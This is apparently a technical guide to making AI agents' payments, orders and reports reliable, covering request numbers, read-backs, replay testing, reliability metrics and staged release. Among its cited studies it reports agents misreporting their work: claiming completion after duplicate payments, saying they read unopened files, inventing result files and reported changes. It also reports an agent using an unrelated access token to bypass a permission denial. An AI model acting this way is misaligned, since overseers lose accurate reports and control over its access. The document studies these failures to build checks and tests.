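A request number makes a repeated request harmless if the service stores the number and returns the original result instead of acting again. This is the best protection for payments and orders where the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached request numbers to every change in 12 simulated workflows, but only three of the workflows had services that used them. Adding the numbers reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45% of trials.

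The number should identify the task, such as "invoice 2217, first payment", and the harness should store it before the first attempt. *Verified Tool Calls* calculates its numbers partly from the agent's identity and the time, so the same payment could get a new number if a second agent takes over the job or the first starts again much later. Services also delete numbers after a while. In the *RetryBench* scenario (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), they keep them for 24 hours, so a retry on Monday of a payment sent on Friday would count as a new payment. Without a valid number, Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect. A "not found" result isn't proof, because the payment may appear later.

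A stated condition is useful for any action whose result software can test. For the invoice, it might be "the account shows exactly one payment of €8,800 for invoice 2217". The words "exactly one" matter because a network can deliver a request twice while the tool reports an ordinary success. In Li's tests, 74% of such runs with strong models ended with duplicates, because no error prompted the models to check. Checking the condition reveals the second payment, but only a request number sent with the first attempt can prevent it.

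The agent should check the condition using a source other than the one that took the command, especially for physical equipment. A controller may report only the commanded valve position, as the light at Three Mile Island did, so a position sensor or a flow meter is better evidence. For a payment, the agent can read the bank's list of transactions instead of the payment tool's log.

The second source also has to be up to date. In Li's tests, agents duplicated actions more often when they could check a list that lagged behind (28% to 31%) than when they had no way to check (13%). Without a list, they usually asked a human operator, who was simulated and always knew the truth. A real operator may not, but asking is still better than relying on an outdated list.

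Before the agent takes an action that could still go wrong, the engineer should prepare a way to undo it. Sah and colleagues divide effects into those that are reversible, those that another action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. A refund, for example, can compensate for a double payment. To make an undo possible, the harness must save the order or payment reference as soon as it receives one. A cancellation or refund can time out too, so it needs its own request number and read-back. The agent shouldn't try to undo a payment that may still be on its way, because the refund could fail and the payment could arrive afterwards.

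### How an error message changes the next step

How the model learns of a failure also matters a lot. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of failure: temporary failures, which call for a retry; errors the model can correct; and refusals, after which it should stop and tell the user.

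When a temporary failure appeared only in the tool result, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in the user's message instead, these five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors. Adding a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped most models.

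But removing the failed call kept Llama-3.1-8B from giving up when it should. Even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the failed call stayed in the context and the note came after it as a new user message, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly, while for the other models, keeping the failed call made little difference on average.

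Woo and colleagues then built software that recognises errors and adds such notes automatically. On the benchmark ToolMaze, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It brought no measurable gain on the tasks from Kraishan's study. The software gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's errors, because it had to infer the type of error from the text. A program that was given the type of each error scored another 17 to 19 points higher. The tool should therefore state the type of failure whenever it has that information.

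The notes also made reports more honest in a small test with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, one Qwen model without the notes made up a result file in 33% of runs, and another did so in 50%. With the notes, they reported the refusal in all 12 runs and made up nothing.

The advice to retry is dangerous for payments, though, and Woo and colleagues limit it to calls that only read data or are safe to repeat. After a payment timeout, the tool could instead return "Outcome unknown. The payment may still go through. Do not send it again. Look up request 2217-1."

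The wording of such a message needs testing. Li tried a safety layer that told the model the layer would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and when requests arrived late, its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect requests still in transit. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid request number and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid number in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger GPT-5.6 models were right every time, but the harness can avoid the risk by attaching the valid number itself.

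### Final reports that people can check

Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action. A manager who reads only the final report would have no reason to look for a second payment.

Agents' reports about ordinary work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In an example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "Pushed changes to remote", but its log contained no command that would have done this.

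*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review tedious, so the rates will be lower for simpler work.

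Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine final reports that contradicted the records claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people with limited time should use it to check claims of success.

To make this easier, each action in a report should point to a logged call and a read-back. For the invoice, the report might look like this:

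| Claim | Logged call | Read-back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid invoice 2217 | Call 14 timed out; call 16 succeeded with the same request number | Bank's list at 15:20: one payment of €8,800 | Confirmed |
| Told the supplier | Call 18: mail server accepted the message | None | Sent, not confirmed |
| Closed the order | None | Order still open | Not done |

The harness should fill in the last three columns, because a model can invent this evidence too, as the climate-control agent did when it reported changes it had not made. A logged call isn't enough without the read-back. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent did add code to create missing database tables, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

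For claims that don't fit such a table, a second model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. But the detector has only the records from before the report. If the log records a payment as successful and the bank later rejects it, the detector will accept the claim that the payment succeeded, so the harness still has to read the account.

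## Testing an agent before it gets real actions

Reading the account shows whether one payment went through. Before an agent may pay or order anything, its engineer needs to know how often it will act wrongly, including when its information is wrong. Public benchmarks can't supply that figure because they use other tools and other data, but the engineer can measure it on the company's own cases:

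1. Record real runs, with every tool call, result and time, and the state of the world before and after.
2. Build a copy of the system in which orders and payments go to a simulation.
3. In each recorded run, find the values on which the action depends.
4. Replay the run up to one of these values, then give the agent the correct value, a silent error, an old value or an explicit failure.
5. Let the agent continue freely from there, several times for each version.
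6. Compare the resulting state of the world with the right one, and the agent's final message with both.
7. Add cases in which the right outcome is to stop and report.

### Building the test cases

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers free software for much of this. The software records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with exactly one response changed. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the software sends it to the real tool. That is acceptable when the agent is looking up a level, but an order has to go to the simulation. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they built RITE's matched cases from a company's workflows. They disabled every step that would have written results to the company's systems.

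They corrupted a value only if a later step used it and it was likely to affect the result. For the tank, the engineer can ask whether a different value would change the right action. Suppose a manager once asked for 25 cubic metres when tank 4 was 85% full, which left room for only 18. The four versions might be:

| Version | Level tool returns | What else the agent can find | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
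| Correct value | 85%, today at 14:00 | Nothing needed | No order |
| Silent error | 58%, today at 14:00 | Flow meters imply 102 cubic metres in the tank | No order, and a report that the sources disagree |
| Old value | 70%, yesterday at 14:00 | A new reading gives 85% | A new reading, then no order |
| Explicit failure | "Sensor not responding" | Flow meters imply 102 cubic metres | No order, and a report of the fault |

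An agent that never places an order would avoid a wrong one in all four versions, so the test also needs runs in which placing an order is correct.

An old value used in a test needs its timestamp so that the agent has a way to recognize it as old. Zhang and colleagues left old values out of RITE because their agents had no information about time and so could not have recognized them. In one AgentCheck case, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, marked with its year. Three of five agents reported that figure as current.

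The version with the correct value serves as a control, because a model may act differently when it repeats a run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a placebo control in which software repeats every recorded action, checks that each result matches the recording exactly, and then lets the agent continue with nothing changed. If the agent places a wrong order in 5% of unchanged runs and 30% of runs with a silent error, the error raises the rate by about 25 percentage points.

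### What the agent could have known

A wrong action in such a test can have several causes. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to change airline reservations, but suppressed the change and returned a success message. They used only tasks that the same model had solved without a fault, and only cases where the agent could have found the truth before relying on the message.

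In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated an unchanged reservation as changed. It never saw the reservation's actual state in 57 of these runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and had seen it beforehand in 17. Only those 17 runs are evidence that agents disregard contrary information. For the other 84, the remedy is to have the agent or the harness check the reservation earlier. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with a false claim rose from 76 to all 115 in that comparison.

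Of the 27 agents that saw the truth too late, 26 had stopped claiming success by the end of the run. A score based on the final message would count them as recovered, although the customer may already have acted on the false claim. He and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for preventing an error, revising a claim and repairing the damage. In the tank example, software can check the simulated order book and tank level after the delivery.

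A language model is a poor substitute for this check. Even when He and colleagues told a judge model which fault to look for, it wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on that fault. Where a model has to do the judging, as with the wording of a report, people should check a sample of its judgments.

For cases in which the agent should stop, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) sorts replies into four groups. If the level sensor doesn't respond, they might look like this:

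- Honest report: "The sensor isn't responding, so I haven't ordered."
- Unfaithful refusal: "I have no access to tank levels."
- Hedged answer: "The tank is probably about half full."
- Fabrication: "The tank is 58% full."

Only the honest report passes. The refusal prevents a wrong order, but its false reason would send an engineer looking for a permissions problem. When a tool does deny permission, AgentCheck requires the agent to report the denial and not look for a way around it. The PocketOS agent would have failed because it used an access token from an unrelated file.

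### Measuring more than success

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 test runs. Ordering is right in 800 of them, and stopping is right in 200.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success: the run ends in the right state | 930 | 900 |
| Wrong actions: an order that the true state doesn't justify | 54 | 6 |
| Undetected wrong actions: neither the agent nor the harness reports them | 40 | 3 |
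| Needless stops: the agent stops although ordering is right | 16 | 94 |

Agent A has the higher success rate, but if a wrong order costs €1,000 and a needless stop costs €20 of someone's time, A's errors cost €54,320 and B's cost €7,880. Undetected errors need their own row because nobody will cancel an order that looks correct.

Consistency over repeats is a further measure. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs of a task, and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with a probability of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced this measure for agents under the name pass^k. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

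$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in eight runs, the chance of two successes in a row is 15/28, or about 54%. The benchmark averages this figure over all tasks.

The 43% applies only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. This agent is much easier to use safely, since the engineer can keep the tenth task away from it. Real agents are somewhere in between. In *E-Bench* (2026), where an agent has to produce exactly the right changes in a product's data, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of runs. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three runs and 58.8% all three times. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved about 40% all three times.

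An agent can also get worse at one task without this showing in its average across tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs of the same task before and after a change. A company can make the same comparison whenever it edits the agent's instructions.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

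$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the engineer needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one in 1,000.

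The action threshold sets how often the agent's actions must be right. A threshold of 95% allows one wrong action in 20, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 60 runs in which it acted and made no errors. A threshold of 99.99%, such as the one for deleting a production volume, takes about 30,000 such runs, so it is usually easier to remove the agent's permission to delete.

The runs have to be independent. If an engineer replays 30 recorded runs 100 times each, the total is 3,000, but the agent may handle each recorded situation the same way every time. The test is then closer to 30 runs, which gives a limit of about 10%. The count also starts again when the agent gets a new model or a new tool.

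If an agent makes no mistakes in a test, that is evidence only about conditions like those in the test. If the level sensor gives a silent error once in 500 readings, 3,000 ordinary runs contain only about six such errors, so it is more efficient to inject them in a separate test. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 runs that each contain a silent error, it acts wrongly in at most 1% of such cases. Since these cases make up one run in 500, they cause at most one wrong action in 50,000 runs. This calculation holds only if the sensor's error rate is known and the injected errors resemble real ones.

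### Research on reliability

Researchers have begun to measure agents' reliability separately from their capability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies the number of repeats, the wording of the task and the rate of tool faults. Software checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking. Agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with heavier changes, such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request.

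The study is small, with 20 tasks, two repeats and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gupta reports that rate limits, where a service refuses calls after receiving too many, did more harm than a mixture of faults. But each was tested in only 80 runs, so the difference of 2.5 percentage points comes from two runs. The drop after rewording, from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs, is better supported.

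The broadest study is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA, which asks an assistant to research questions. Their 12 metrics fall into four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources each time?
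- Robustness: how much of its accuracy does it keep when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how serious is the harm?

The overall score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Their consistency score for outcomes is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds in 90% of runs, and 0 for one that succeeds in 50%.

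Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores and describes two problems that the researchers fixed. An earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or online. The researchers also added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy again rose noticeably, but reliability rose much less, and on GAIA these two models were no more reliable than their predecessors.

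The evidence for the newest models comes from programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. On these figures, Opus 5.5 is the better choice if a company can check several attempts and keep the best. An agent that sends an order has only one attempt, so GPT-6 Astra's consistency suits it better, although neither result involved false tool data.

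### Will better models solve the problem?

Some evidence suggests that reliability improves with capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on tasks within the models' reach, newer models succeeded more often across repeated runs than older ones on every benchmark except HealthBench. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), newer models usually did better too, most clearly at following rules about how to carry out a task. Rabanser and colleagues also found far fewer rule violations in the latest models, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violations. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that most findings about what agents can't do describe models that companies have since replaced, and recommends repeating the tests on each new model.

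Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect, and that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made tool calls fail or slow down at random. As the fault rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro started higher than GLM-5-Turbo but fell nearly twice as far.

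*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that models ranked differently on short tasks than on very long ones, and called the ranking on very long tasks a reliability ranking. This is weaker evidence for the same view, because success on very long tasks also depends on capability.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Across the 15 models on Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But failing consistently also raises the score. The least accurate model has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate model's 0.85. The score mostly leaves out the rise in accuracy, which is a real gain for a company that wants fewer failed tasks. The lack of consistency is still a problem for a company deciding which tasks an agent can do unsupervised.

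Neither side has much evidence about silent errors. Rabanser and colleagues injected failures of connections, logins and tool calls, and most models coped so well that their results barely differed. AgentCheck tested both such failures and silent errors, and all five agents did worst when data was old, contradictory, irrelevant or missing without an error message. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after timeouts from 30% to 100%, but the agent still passed only three or four of ten cases with old data. Those models are no longer current, but Zhang and colleagues found that silent errors also roughly halved the success of models from 2026. Better models will probably need fewer checks for ordinary mistakes, but there is no comparable evidence yet that they can do without independent checks on their data.

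### Stages of release

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a protected trial, and demand more as its autonomy grows. An agent that succeeds in 90% of cases and fails unpredictably in the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, and still be unacceptable on its own. For tank 4, the stages might be:

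| Stage | What the agent may do | Moves up after | Moves back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read data and report the free space | Passing the replay test, then 300 correct reports in a row | Already at the lowest stage |
| Proposals | Draft orders that only a person can send | 300 drafts in a row without a wrong order | One report with an invented value |
| Reversible actions | Send orders that the plant can still cancel | 300 orders in a row without a wrong one | Four wrong orders within 100, or one undetected wrong order |
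| The rest | Open the filling valve through a tool that checks both level sensors | Already at the highest stage | One wrong opening |

In the proposal stage, the person should decide what to do before seeing the agent's draft, since people who only approve requests tend to accept them. When the person and the agent disagree, someone has to find out which was right, because people make mistakes too. They can also agree and both be wrong if they relied on the same faulty sensor, so on some days someone should measure the level in another way.

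The limit of four wrong orders in 100 is a compromise. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would reach it in about 2% of such batches, while one that is wrong 5% of the time would reach it in about 74%. A single undetected error moves the agent back, because nobody would have cancelled that order.

At three orders a day, 300 orders take 100 days and show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in 1,000 would take nearly three years, and the plant will probably have changed the model by then. Experience with orders can't justify letting the agent open the valve unsupervised, so that stage depends on the checks inside the valve tool.

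After any change to the model, the instructions or the tools, the engineer should repeat the replay test and return the agent to the proposal stage until it qualifies again. Some changes come without notice, as may have happened in the tests on Chicago's crime data. Running a few dozen of the recorded cases every night would reveal a large change before the agent places the next day's orders.
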